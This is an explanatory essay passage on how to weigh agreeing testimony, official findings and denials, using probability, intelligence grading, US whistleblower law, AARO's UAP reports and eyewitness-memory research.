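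Now suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 1 per cent chance of a single shared error that makes all five report it anyway. Pilots in five different aircraft who have never met could all be fooled by sunlight flashing off the same satellite, for example. The probability of five false reports is then

$$0.01+0.99\times 0.09^5\approx 0.010006$$

and the probability of five true ones is 0.9⁵, or 0.590. The ratio is about 59, and the odds on the one-in-a-million claim are about 1 in 17,000. Without a shared error, five false reports would happen about six times in a million, so nearly all of the 0.010006 comes from that 1 per cent.

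| Witnesses, all agreeing | Ratio if they are independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 45 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 68 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 35 |

The right-hand column peaks at three witnesses and then falls. Each witness would miss a real event one time in ten, so at least one in a group of ten would usually miss it. Reports from all ten are therefore slightly suspicious.

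In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated the same effect for police line-ups, using error rates from experiments in which people watched a staged crime. Witnesses picked out the culprit 52 per cent of the time when he was in the line-up. When he wasn't, 80 per cent picked somebody, which gives an innocent suspect in a line-up of six about a 13 per cent chance of being chosen. They then assumed that a small share of line-ups are biased, perhaps by accident, so that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect whether he is guilty or not.

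If one line-up in a hundred is biased in this way, and the suspect starts with a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of his guilt to 95 per cent. If one in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this with an old rule of the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him. Capital cases had 23 judges, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses leave the probability of guilt barely above 50 per cent.

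The effect is this strong because line-up witnesses are so unreliable. If half of them normally fail to recognise the right man, it is nearly impossible for 23 out of 23 to pick the same man unless something is influencing them. It isn't suspicious when 23 people agree that a building burned down, because witnesses rarely get that wrong.

### Can enough witnesses prove a miracle?

In his essay on miracles, Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even less probable than the miracle. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, replied that enough witnesses can always meet this standard if they are independent and each tells the truth more often than not, because the probability that all of them are wrong eventually falls below that of any miracle. John Earman, a philosopher of science, developed this argument in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000).

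Babbage's reply is mathematically correct, but critics have questioned its assumption that the witnesses are independent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) quotes Peter Millican, a Hume scholar, who asks how anyone could know that a given set of witnesses is independent. Some people are swayed towards what others say they saw, and some contrarians are swayed away from it. The blog also considers the apostle Paul's statement that five hundred people saw the risen Jesus, which is a single report of five hundred witnesses.

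In *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), Arif Ahmed argues that witnesses can lack independence even under ideal conditions. He imagines a ring of sealed cells facing a stage. Each cell holds an honest, sceptical and sensible witness who has never had contact with the others. At the appointed time, each witness writes down what happens on the stage, and every report says that a man walked across a tank of water without support.

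The witnesses can't have influenced one another, but their reports still fail a condition that Babbage's multiplication needs. Given that no miracle happened, one false report must not make the next more probable. (Given a miracle, one true report must not make the next more probable either.) Suppose you are the man on the stage and know it was a trick. You open the first report and find that the witness believed it was a miracle. You now know that the trick was good enough to fool a sensible person, so you expect the second witness to have believed it too.

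Suppose the chance of a real miracle is one in a million, and the chance of an illusion good enough to fool every cell is one in a thousand. Both would produce exactly the same reports, so the illusion remains a thousand times more probable than the miracle however many reports there are. Five hundred reports rule out drunkenness, lies and bad eyesight, but they raise the probability of the miracle only from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

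Philosophical Disquisitions notes that anyone who thinks miracles are more common than perfect illusions will get the opposite result. Ahmed answers that even religious people should start out sceptical of any particular miracle, since they reject most of those that other religions report. He also limits the argument to witnesses who all have the same kind of evidence. A stagehand who filled the tank, or a diver underneath it, might catch a trick that fools everyone in the ring of cells. A few witnesses who would go wrong in different ways can therefore provide stronger evidence than hundreds who would go wrong in the same way. I think this is the most useful point in the debate, because it accepts Babbage's theorem and shifts the dispute to how probable the best shared error is.

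There are exceptions to the preference for variety. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that repeated tests with one instrument sometimes count for more than tests with several (recounted in Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025, *The problem of dependency*). Suppose one bird-recognition gadget in ten is always right, and the other nine answer at random, giving "goose" a fifth of the time. Two "goose" readings from one gadget are about 3.8 times as likely if the bird is a goose as if it isn't. For readings from two different gadgets, the ratio is only 2.4. A gadget that gives "goose" twice is more likely to be a reliable one, and that matters a lot when most gadgets answer at random. If half the gadgets are reliable, two different gadgets give stronger evidence, with a ratio of 36 against 26 for one.

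This carries over to witnesses only when each answer is a new test. An informant who correctly describes five rooms that an investigator can check has earned some trust about a sixth. Telling the same story five times doesn't earn that trust, because it shows only that the informant remembers the story.

Agreement also adds no evidence if each witness's testimony is worthless on its own, as the Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson has argued. Each testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying these ratios still gives 1.

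### When several reports are really one

Sources can depend on each other in more than one way. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis. The doctors may have read the same test results, talked to each other, or learned the same mistakes at the same school. The researchers say that untrained people tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, though they seem to judge shared backgrounds better.

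Their example is a weather forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. You think there is a 50 per cent chance of a storm tomorrow. Your friend Alex says there will be one, and your confidence rises to 68 per cent. Then Jessie says the same. If they heard different forecasts, you should now be 82 per cent confident, but if they heard the same one, only 76 per cent. Jessie's report still helps in the second case, because Alex is less likely to have misheard if Jessie agrees. However many friends repeat that one forecast, your confidence cannot go above 80 per cent.

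The earlier relay figures follow the same pattern. One person who heard the original witness gives a ratio of 14. A second person who heard the same witness separately raises it to 69, and more listeners move it toward a limit of 90. These listeners can establish very firmly what the witness said, but they add no evidence about whether the witness was right.

Independent sources are harder to count when someone has already combined the reports for you. Suppose you hear only from Danny, who has talked to Alex and Jessie. How much weight Danny's report deserves depends on whether Danny noticed that both had heard the same forecast, which you can't calculate from outside. The same is true of an official who has interviewed dozens of people and tells the public the overall conclusion. The number of interviews matters less than how many separate origins the stories had and whether the interviewer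 checked.

#### Circular reporting

Sometimes a claim seems to be confirmed by a source that is only repeating it. In 2008 an American student added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying that it is also called the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers and books repeated the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers as evidence for it. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. It can happen without anyone being dishonest, except perhaps the person who first made the claim.

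Suppose your neighbour says she saw a dodo from her window, and she tells the postman. The local newspaper quotes the postman and "a second resident", who is her brother. She then shows you the cutting as proof that other people have seen the bird too. If you write down every report and draw an arrow to it from wherever the speaker got it, you will have four reports that all trace back to her.

Usually some of the arrows are missing, because people forget or protect their sources. A few signs help to fill them in:

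- **Shared phrases.** If the bird is real, independent witnesses should agree that it was large and grey. They have no reason to agree that it "waddled like a bishop". The best signs are odd comparisons and mistakes, such as the same misspelt name, since the truth of the story can't explain those. Ordinary jargon proves little, because colleagues talk alike anyway.
- **Shared dates.** Find the earliest dated record of what each person said. If a detail turns up in everyone's account only after a certain broadcast, the broadcast is probably where they got it. A diary entry from before the broadcast is worth a great deal.
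- **Common acquaintances.** Ask who introduced each witness to the investigator, and where they worked before. In Scientific American's *Here’s What I Learned as the U.S. Government’s UFO Hunter*, Sean Kirkpatrick, AARO's former director, says that the main promoters of the hidden-craft story have known one another for decades, and he calls it a textbook case of circular reporting.

A story can be true even if every account of it traces back to one origin. The woman at the window may have seen a dodo. Her testimony counts once, with whatever likelihood ratio it deserves, and the newspaper adds no further evidence.

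Sources are much harder to trace in larger networks. In Olsson's 2011 computer model, simulated people pass opinions to their neighbours and treat everyone they hear from as an independent source. Pilditch and colleagues point out that people in models like this count the same evidence twice and become more certain than it justifies. Real people have the same trouble, and nobody can see the whole network their friends belong to.

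### How intelligence services grade a report

British naval intelligence developed a grading system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer gives every report a letter for the source and a number for the information, and is supposed to choose the two separately.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
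| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

In the Admiralty Code, the letter reflects the source's past record, so even an impressive new source gets an F. The number reflects how this particular report fits with other information. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* explains that B2 means the source has a strong record and the report is consistent with others but has no independent confirmation yet. An older version of the scale described grade 1 as "confirmed by other sources", a grade that circular reporting will produce by mistake.

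The letter-grade system handles a chain of informants poorly because one letter has to cover several people. A trusted officer who passes on a stranger's story could get an A, though the stranger deserves an F. It would be safer to give each person in the chain a separate letter.

Experiments suggest that people find it hard to judge the letter and the number separately. In research from the 1960s, officers mostly gave matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3. In a 1975 study, US Army captains compared graded reports and then assigned a probability to each grade. In about a third of cases, the two sets of answers conflicted or did not show which report the captain believed more.

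The psychologist David Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts who judged the same grade twice were less consistent when its letter and number conflicted sharply, as in A5 or E1. In a later pair of experiments, 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public rated bare grades on scales from 0 to 100. But under a different measure of error, answers were most consistent for mildly mismatched grades such as A3. Reanalysis of the 2023 data found the same pattern, so the original effect may have come from the way the researchers scored consistency.

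When asked how accurate a report was likely to be, participants gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they usually gave more weight to the letter, even though it grades the source. Analysts and the public behaved much alike. The participants saw only grades, not actual reports, so the experiments can't show how much a source's standing would sway people when a well-regarded official tells a story that conflicts with nearly everything else on file, which is roughly an A5.

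## Read oaths, official findings and denials for what they assert

Suppose the neighbour swears an affidavit that she saw a dodo. The parish council spends a fortnight on her complaint and decides that it appears credible enough to pass to the county. A zoo spokesman then tells a reporter that the zoo has no verifiable evidence of dodos in the area. All three statements could be honest whether or not there is a dodo in the hen run.

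It helps to ask who is making an official statement, what they did to find out, and what would make it false. The affidavit is false if the neighbour didn't believe she saw a dodo. The council's decision is wrong if it had no reasonable grounds for taking her seriously. The spokesman's reply is false if the zoo has evidence of a living dodo, such as a fresh feather. None of these depends simply on whether the bird exists.

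A single verb can imply that a claim is true, as "revealed" does, or false, as "debunked" does. The Office of Rep. Burlison wrote in a letter that Grusch "revealed the existence" of a crash retrieval programme. Nobody can reveal something that doesn't exist, so the wording presupposes what Grusch's testimony was supposed to establish. "Testified" would have left the question open.

### What an oath adds

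Under federal law, a witness commits perjury by wilfully stating under oath something material that the witness does not believe to be true. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A witness who swears to a sincere mistake does not commit perjury.

How much an oath strengthens a report therefore depends on why false reports of that kind happen. Suppose witnesses report a claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true. When it is false, they report it 10 per cent of the time, 2 per cent through lying and 8 per cent by mistake. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. An oath that prevents nine in ten of the lies cuts the false-report rate from 10 to 8.2 per cent and raises the ratio only to 11. If 8 per cent were lies and 2 per cent mistakes, the same oath would raise the ratio to 32. An oath adds much more in a dispute over who signed a cheque, where a false report is more likely to be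 a lie, than in a report of a light in the sky, where it is more likely to be a mistake.

Grusch was mostly passing on what others had told him, so he would have committed perjury if he had invented his informants, but not if he had accurately repeated their mistakes.

A sworn answer can also be true but misleading. In the case behind *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, in Zurich. He had also had a personal account, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true. The justices thought the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question and asked again.

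### A false answer to the Senate

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". In June the *Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the agency records of its customers' calls every day.

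Clapper first told NBC he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. Later that month he wrote to the committee's chair that the answer had been "clearly erroneous", because he had been thinking of a different surveillance programme. The two explanations seem incompatible, since the first suggests he chose his words and the second that he misunderstood the question. Wyden said he had sent the question a day ahead and given Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer afterwards. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, although knowingly lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath.

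The denial was clearly worded and came from a senior official in a position to know, but a single document proved it false. Such a denial can therefore be untrue when the subject is secret.

Suppose officials would publicly deny a secret programme 80 per cent of the time if it existed (and otherwise decline to comment), and 99 per cent of the time if it didn't. A denial then multiplies the odds that the programme exists by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81. On these figures, a denial is weak evidence against the programme, which contradicts the popular idea that a denial is confirmation.

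People who expect a large cover-up to leak can also cite Clapper's case. A leak contradicted his answer less than three months later, and members of the committee already knew it was wrong when he gave it.

### What "credible" and "urgent" mean in the whistleblower law

Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act in 1998 so that employees could report serious problems involving secrets without leaking them. The procedure now stands in the U.S. Code, and it runs as follows:

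1. An employee or contractor who wants to take a complaint to Congress submits it to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government.
2. The inspector general decides whether it is an "urgent concern". This is a legal category and has little to do with haste. It covers serious problems, abuses or breaches of law in an intelligence activity, false statements to Congress about one, wilful withholding of important facts from Congress, and reprisals for reporting any of these.
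3. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". The clock used to start when the complaint arrived. Since a change to the law in December 2024, it has started when the employee confirms an intention to tell Congress.
4. If the complaint appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
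5. If it doesn't, the employee may contact the committees directly, after notifying the head of the agency and getting instructions on how to protect the secrets involved.

A complaint can therefore reach Congress whichever way the inspector general decides. The finding mostly determines who delivers it.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Statement on Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2019) explains the basis for a finding on a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The complainant had not been on the call, but the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, established that the complainant had authorised access to the information and sources cited, knew the subject, and had direct knowledge of some of the alleged conduct. His preliminary review also found other information that supported the complaint. He concluded that there were "reasonable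 grounds to believe" that the concern "appeared credible", which is a weaker claim than that it was true. His office had been giving employees a leaflet that said they needed first-hand knowledge, but Atkinson pointed out that the law contains no such requirement.

In 2026 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, attacked this finding in a press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, objecting that Atkinson had relied on second-hand information and two biased witnesses. The release is partisan, as its title shows, but nobody disputes that the complainant learned of the call from others. The public could check the complaint against the White House's own record of the call, released in September 2019.

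Inspectors general can also disagree about whether a complaint is urgent. In May 2025 someone accused Gabbard of restricting a secret report for political purposes, and an intelligence agency's lawyers of failing to report a possible crime. The inspector general's office found that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true, according to KRDO. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, then concluded that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. Congressional leaders still received the complaint, nine months after it was filed. Christopher Fox, who had succeeded Johnson by then, told them that he would probably not have counted it as urgent at all, as Newsday (2026) reported. (Fox had previously been an aide in Gabbard's office.)

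Fox's reasoning on the first allegation, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*, was that the complainant could observe that few people had received the report but could not reasonably have known why.

Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House intelligence committee that he had only 14 days to rule on a complaint about a secret matter and was not confident that his investigators had the evidence they needed. He was asking Congress for more powers, so he had a reason to stress the obstacles. He also reported that his office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years, but not how many appeared credible or turned out to be true. Without such figures, nobody can work out how much a finding that a complaint appears credible should raise the probability that it is true.

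Grusch's complaint received a "credible and urgent" finding in 2022. According to New Lines Magazine's *UFOs Are Going Mainstream*, the inspector general's office spent months investigating each of his claims before it was satisfied. But the inspector general wrote in 2023 that he had conducted no audit, inspection, evaluation or review of alleged UAP programmes that would let him answer a congressman's questions about them, The Hill reported.

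### Five ways of saying that nothing has turned up

Officials who discuss UAP usually describe what their office has found and rarely say that there are no alien craft. Small differences in their wording change the claim.

| Wording | What the speaker asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence" | The speaker knows of nothing that deserves to be called evidence. | Whether anybody looked, and whether the speaker is counting testimony |
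| "No verifiable evidence" | The office has confirmed nothing that it received. | Accounts that are true but that the office couldn't check |
| "No empirical evidence" | The office has no object, sample or measurement that supports the claim. | Testimony and documents, whether true or false |
| "Unresolved" | The available data don't settle the cause. | Every cause that fits the data, including balloons |
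| "Attributable to prosaic objects" | These particular cases were balloons, birds, drones or something else familiar. | All other cases, how certain each identification is, and who was flying the drone |

The claim that there is "no evidence" is usually false if taken literally. Grusch's sworn statement is evidence, however weak, as long as its likelihood ratio is above 1. Someone who says "no evidence" normally means "no good evidence", and it is fair to ask what evidence they would have accepted.

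Kosloski told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2024 that AARO had not discovered "any verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings, activity, or technology". The word "verifiable" makes the statement more accurate, but it also makes it partly about what AARO was able to check. The statement would be true if a witness had described a real vault that AARO could not get into, or if every story AARO heard was a rumour. Which is more likely depends on how thoroughly AARO could search, which the section on missing evidence covers.

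The word "extraterrestrial" also narrows the denial. Grusch used the broader phrase "non-human origin", and some people who believe him think the makers are not from another planet. Kosloski didn't literally contradict them. But his denial would be evasive if his office had found a craft of unknown non-human manufacture, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he was being evasive.

"Unresolved" causes the most confusion. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon described its first release of files in May 2026 as cases in which the government could not reach a definitive conclusion, possibly because the data were insufficient. Kosloski explained that AARO can resolve only what it understands. An alien craft would therefore probably stay unresolved, but so would a balloon in a blurred video, and blurred videos are very common. Citing AARO's historical report, a reporter told Senator Kirsten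 Gillibrand that there was no evidence of secret alien programmes. That could be true, and so could Gillibrand's reading of the same report as proof that the government had taken sightings seriously for 75 years and left about half of them unexplained.

Some replies are so narrow that they barely address the question. One of Fox's investigators asked an agency's inspector general whether his office had any reviews or investigations under way on a certain matter. The office answered that it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although its review had started eight days earlier. Fox regards this answer as obstruction, but it may also have been literally true if nobody had yet written down anything that fitted the request. As in Bronston's case, the way to find out whether there is a review is to repeat the original question and ask for a yes or no.

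A denial is stronger evidence if it would be easy to prove false. "I have read the complete list of secret programmes, and none of them involves a recovered craft" is false if one of them does, or if the speaker hasn't read the list. "We are not aware of any such programme" is false only if somebody in the office knows about one.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

Federal whistleblowers risk demotion and firing, according to *Whistleblower Protection*, a 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Before Grusch testified in public, his lawyer, McCullough, had already complained of months of reprisals (*David Grusch PPD 19 Procedural Filing*). Grusch can't have expected to testify without consequences, which is a good reason to think he was sincere.

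It is a much weaker reason to think he was right. A witness can gain attention, a following or paid work from an extraordinary story, but conviction alone is often enough motive to tell it. Someone who is certain that the government is hiding a crashed craft may think it worth losing a job to say so, and people have given up far more for false beliefs. Sincere mistakes also have legal protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* provisions, employees lose their protection against reprisals only if they knew that the complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true. A stricter rule would scare off people with accurate but incomplete information.

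The threat of reprisal also silences people whose reports are true. If it silences half of the accurate witnesses and half of the sincerely mistaken ones, the ratio between them stays the same. Only liars are likely to be deterred more than the others, because they don't believe they have anything important to disclose.

Agencies have reasons to deny a secret programme that exists. Officials are not allowed to disclose classified information, and exposure could embarrass them or help a foreign government. But lying to Congress is risky, because any employee can report a false statement about an intelligence activity as an urgent concern. An official who wants to avoid both disclosure and lying can decline to answer or offer to answer in a closed session.

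Obstruction is poor evidence of any particular secret. Fox complained that agencies "delay, deter, deny" when he investigates them, but the dispute he described at greatest length was about who had mishandled a draft memo. Officials who stonewall over a memo would probably also stonewall over a spacecraft, so stonewalling alone doesn't show which one is involved.

Testimony counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interest. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets courts admit some hearsay from a person who can't testify, if the statement could cost them money or expose them to legal liability, so that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true. This too is a test of what the speaker believes. A man who confesses to a burglary is probably not lying, and he is unlikely to be mistaken about whether he broke into a house. Someone who gives up a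 career to report what colleagues told him about a hangar is probably not lying either, but he could more easily be mistaken.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. The same caution is useful outside court. If an official admits that her agency misled Congress about a budget, the admission is against her interest, but her opinion about what the money bought may not be.

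It can be hard to tell whether a statement serves the speaker's interest. Kosloski told the senators that AARO has "some very anomalous objects" in its records. People who think AARO exists to explain sightings away would see this as an admission against interest that deserves extra weight, while people who think the office needs unexplained cases to keep its funding would expect its director to say it.

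## Estimate how often credible observers are wrong

Sincere and well-qualified people make mistakes. In October 2026 the Pentagon released an account by federal agents of a large triangular craft that shot away from a standstill with no noise or exhaust, according to CBS News' *New UFO files include details of strange triangular craft* (2026). Federal agents are probably very reliable, but to judge their account we need to know how often people like them give a report like this one when there is nothing extraordinary in the sky.

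### Why a good observer's reports can all be wrong

If a pilot recognises 999 of every 1,000 things she sees in the sky, and sees 10,000 things over her career, she will fail to recognise ten. She has no reason to report the other 9,990, so she files ten reports. If the sky holds nothing extraordinary, all ten are about ordinary things such as balloons and planets. She is an excellent observer, but her 99.9 per cent accuracy doesn't make each report 99.9 per cent likely to describe something strange.

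Honest observers still make false reports when they are mistaken. Skill reduces mistakes only about the things it covers. A pilot who has seen thousands of airliners, for example, may never have seen a spacecraft burn up.

The relevant error rate is the probability that someone who encounters an ordinary but unfamiliar thing will describe it as extraordinary. Measuring it requires knowing what was really there and counting everyone who saw it, including people who thought nothing of it. Investigators' case files rarely allow this. They show what share of reports turned out to have ordinary causes, which is a different number, but they also show what fools people and how badly.

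### AARO's figures for two years

AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in the summer of 2026, covers June 2024 to May 2025. AARO received 319 new reports in that period, 35 of them about events from earlier years. The table compares the 319 reports with the 757 in AARO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*.

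| What happened to the new reports | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 49 | 114 |
| Recommended for closure, awaiting review | 243 | 3 |
| Archived for lack of data | 444 | 191 |
| Sent for further analysis | 21 | 9 |
| Merged with another report of the same event | none listed | 2 |
| Total | 757 | 319 |

In both years AARO archived about 60 per cent of the new reports and sent just under 3 per cent to intelligence and science specialists.

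In fiscal 2025 its analysts also closed 256 cases from earlier years, bringing the total resolved to 370. All of them had ordinary causes, such as balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft and drones. New modelling software let the analysts identify 238 of the cases, nearly two-thirds, as satellite flares, which occur when sunlight glints off a satellite. An observer at the right angle sees a bright orb for anything from a fraction of a second to several minutes.

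Civilian pilots tended to estimate that the objects they reported were at 45,000 to 60,000 feet. AARO traced many of these reports to satellites, most of which orbit more than a million feet up. Some other reports, from near military sites or critical infrastructure, suggested performance beyond any known technology, but no technical data came with them. One would expect the data to be missing whether the apparent performance came from a misjudged distance or the witness saw something remarkable that no suitable instrument was pointed at.

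#### Older counts

J. Allen Hynek, an astronomer who advised the Air Force on UFOs, came to believe that some encounters might have otherworldly causes, but he still thought pilots made relatively poor witnesses. *Pilots and UFOs* (Oberg, 2011) gives Hynek's misperception rates as 88 per cent for military pilots and 89 per cent for commercial pilots, compared with 50 per cent for the best class of witness. These rates cover only the sightings people reported, so they don't show that pilots see badly. Pilots spend thousands of hours looking at the sky and will see more odd lights than someone who works indoors.

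Allan Hendry investigated 1,307 UFO sightings in the 1970s and explained 88.6 per cent of them, according to *Allan Hendry study* (2013). Bright stars and planets accounted for 29 per cent of all cases, advertising planes for 19, other aircraft for 15, meteors and falling space debris for 9, and balloons for 5. Another 36 cases were unusable. The remaining 113 were unidentified, though Hendry thought all but 20 of them might have an ordinary cause.

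An error rate measured in one place or time may not apply to another. A review of Hendry's book, *ufo handbook* (2010), points out that Britain has no such advertising planes, so British reports must come from other mistakes. Satellite flares are not among Hendry's main causes, but by 2020 Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites, accounted for 18 to 25 per cent of the reports reaching two American civilian groups.

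### Five pilots and a row of satellites

One case helps explain the misjudged altitudes. On 10 August 2022 two Air Canada airliners were flying to Vancouver about 160 miles apart. The captain and co-pilot of the rear aircraft saw four or five lights, each brighter than the International Space Station, fade and seem to merge into one large craft. Three pilots in the front aircraft then watched a white, cigar-shaped object move along the horizon, and one of them took two photographs and a video. They thought it was 20 to 30 nautical miles away, at about their own height. At that distance it would have been up to nearly a mile long and travelling at about 1,100 mph.

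Buettner, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Space Situational Awareness to Mitigate Risk*, used the stars in the photographs to determine the object's direction. They then calculated where 52 Starlink satellites, which SpaceX had launched about nine hours earlier, would have appeared from the cockpit. The satellites were in the same part of the constellation Gemini as the object.

*Extreme Flaring of Starlink Satellites* (Mallama and Cole, 2024) explains why the satellites were so bright. SpaceX puts a mirror-like coating on the underside of each one to reflect sunlight into space, which makes the satellites dimmer for astronomers. But when the sun is about 30 degrees below the horizon and a satellite is low in the sky in the sun's direction, the coating reflects sunlight towards the observer, as it did over the Pacific. The satellites were 1,608 kilometres away on average, at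 least 29 times as far as the pilots estimated.

With the right distance, the measurements stop being strange. The object covered 1.5 degrees of sky, which at 1,608 kilometres is 42 kilometres, a long line of satellites. Between the photographs it moved about 0.26 degrees a second, or 0.0045 radians, so its speed across the line of sight was

$$1{,}608\ \text{km}\times 0.0045\ \text{per second}\approx 7.3\ \text{km/s}$$

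which is close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

The pilots also reported that the object crossed 90 degrees of sky in about two minutes. Buettner and colleagues treat this as consistent with the photographs, but at 0.26 degrees a second the crossing would have taken nearly six minutes, so the crew probably misjudged the time or the angle as well. All five pilots agreed that there was one large object, but they were looking at the same satellites, so their agreement adds little evidence.

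### When investigators know what was there

On the evening of 3 March 1968, a failed Soviet spacecraft, Zond IV, broke up over the eastern United States, and hundreds of people from Kentucky to Pennsylvania watched a line of glowing fragments cross the sky. The Air Force collected 78 reports, about 30 of them fairly complete. Hartmann counted what those 30 contained in *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*, a chapter of the University of Colorado's UFO study for the Air Force.

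Twelve witnesses suggested a meteor or a re-entry, and 20 correctly reported no sound. But 13 put the objects less than 20 miles away, and five put them below 10,000 feet, although the debris was burning up at about 100 miles. Seven described a rocket, a cigar or a saucer, and three reported windows. One described a fuselage of flat sheets with a "riveted together look". Hartmann calls this the "airship effect", in which people see separate lights moving together and imagine a body connecting them.

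Of the 30 people who saw the slow line of burning debris and wrote a full account, seven described a craft, a false-report rate of 23 per cent. If nobody else among the 78 people in the file described a craft, the rate for the whole file was 9 per cent. If 700 people saw the debris, and nobody who kept quiet thought it was a craft, the rate was 1 per cent. Which rate applies depends on how a report reached you.

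The Phoenix Lights, the best-known American mass sighting, are a similar case. Thousands of people in Arizona saw them on 13 March 1997. Bullard's *Calibrating the Instrument* attributes them to five military aircraft flying in a V at 6,100 metres with their landing lights on. (A second set of lights two hours later was flares.) One family reported a black, silent V-shaped craft 30 metres overhead, with arms 210 metres long. Bright lights against a dark sky make the stars between them seem to vanish, as if a solid body were blocking them.

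| Event | What was there | Accounts studied | Accounts of a solid craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zond IV, 1968 | Burning debris about 100 miles up | About 30 | 7 |
| Phoenix Lights, 1997 | Five aircraft at 6,100 metres | 128 | 37% |
| Pacific airliners, 2022 | Satellites about 1,608 kilometres away | 5 pilots | 5 |

These rates are probably too high, since the accounts come from people who thought the sight worth reporting, and people remember these cases because so many witnesses were wrong. Still, honest people clearly often see solid craft when there are only lights.

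Bullard, who thinks that some UFOs are a real anomaly, uses the same cases to defend witnesses. Of the Phoenix witnesses who gave a number, 68 per cent reported five lights. Among accounts that described the pattern or direction, 87 per cent described a triangle and 79 per cent said it was heading south. He concludes that witnesses are reliable about visible features but not about size, altitude and speed. The evidence supports him, although the 37 per cent who reported a structure presumably thought they could see that too.

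A witness's manner is a poor guide to whether their account is accurate. In September 1967 Hartmann saw part of a satellite burn up over Tucson and asked through a newspaper for other accounts. Of the 15 he received, about a quarter were accurate and about a quarter were seriously misleading. The most misleading came from an articulate woman who seemed an astute observer. She clearly described the object falling in front of mountains a few miles away.

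### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have studied witnesses to crimes far more than witnesses to lights in the sky. In *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a review of this research, a US National Research Council committee noted that mistaken identification had played a part in about three-quarters of the wrongful convictions overturned by DNA tests. That sample includes only wrongful convictions, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of all witnesses are wrong. The committee recommended that police have line-ups run by officers who don't know which person is the suspect, and that they immediately record how sure the witness is.

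A witness's confidence is informative at first but becomes less so over time. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. Witnesses who picked the suspect with high confidence at the first test were right about 95 per cent of the time or better under fair conditions, such as a suspect who didn't stand out and a warning that the culprit might be absent. Witnesses with low confidence did much worse. By the time of a trial, confidence may show little about accuracy. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied 161 of the convictions overturned by DNA evidence and found that in 92 of them the witnesses had admitted to being unsure at first.

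Other people's reactions can distort how witnesses remember a sighting. Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) showed a security video to 352 people and asked them to find the gunman in a set of photographs that didn't include him. All 352 picked an innocent man. Those who were then told they had chosen the suspect remembered being more certain and having a better view than those who were told nothing. An investigator who tells a pilot that several colleagues have seen the same craft could easily have the same effect.

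The verb in a question can change a witness's estimate. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed 45 students clips of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who heard that the cars "smashed" into each other gave an average of 41 mph, and those who heard "contacted" gave 32. In the four clips where the true speed was known, the cars were going 20, 30, 40 and 40 mph. The students' average estimates were 38, 36, 40 and 36, so they hardly followed the true speed. In a second experiment with 150 students, 16 of the 50 who had heard "smashed" remembered a week later seeing broken glass that wasn't in the clip, against 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

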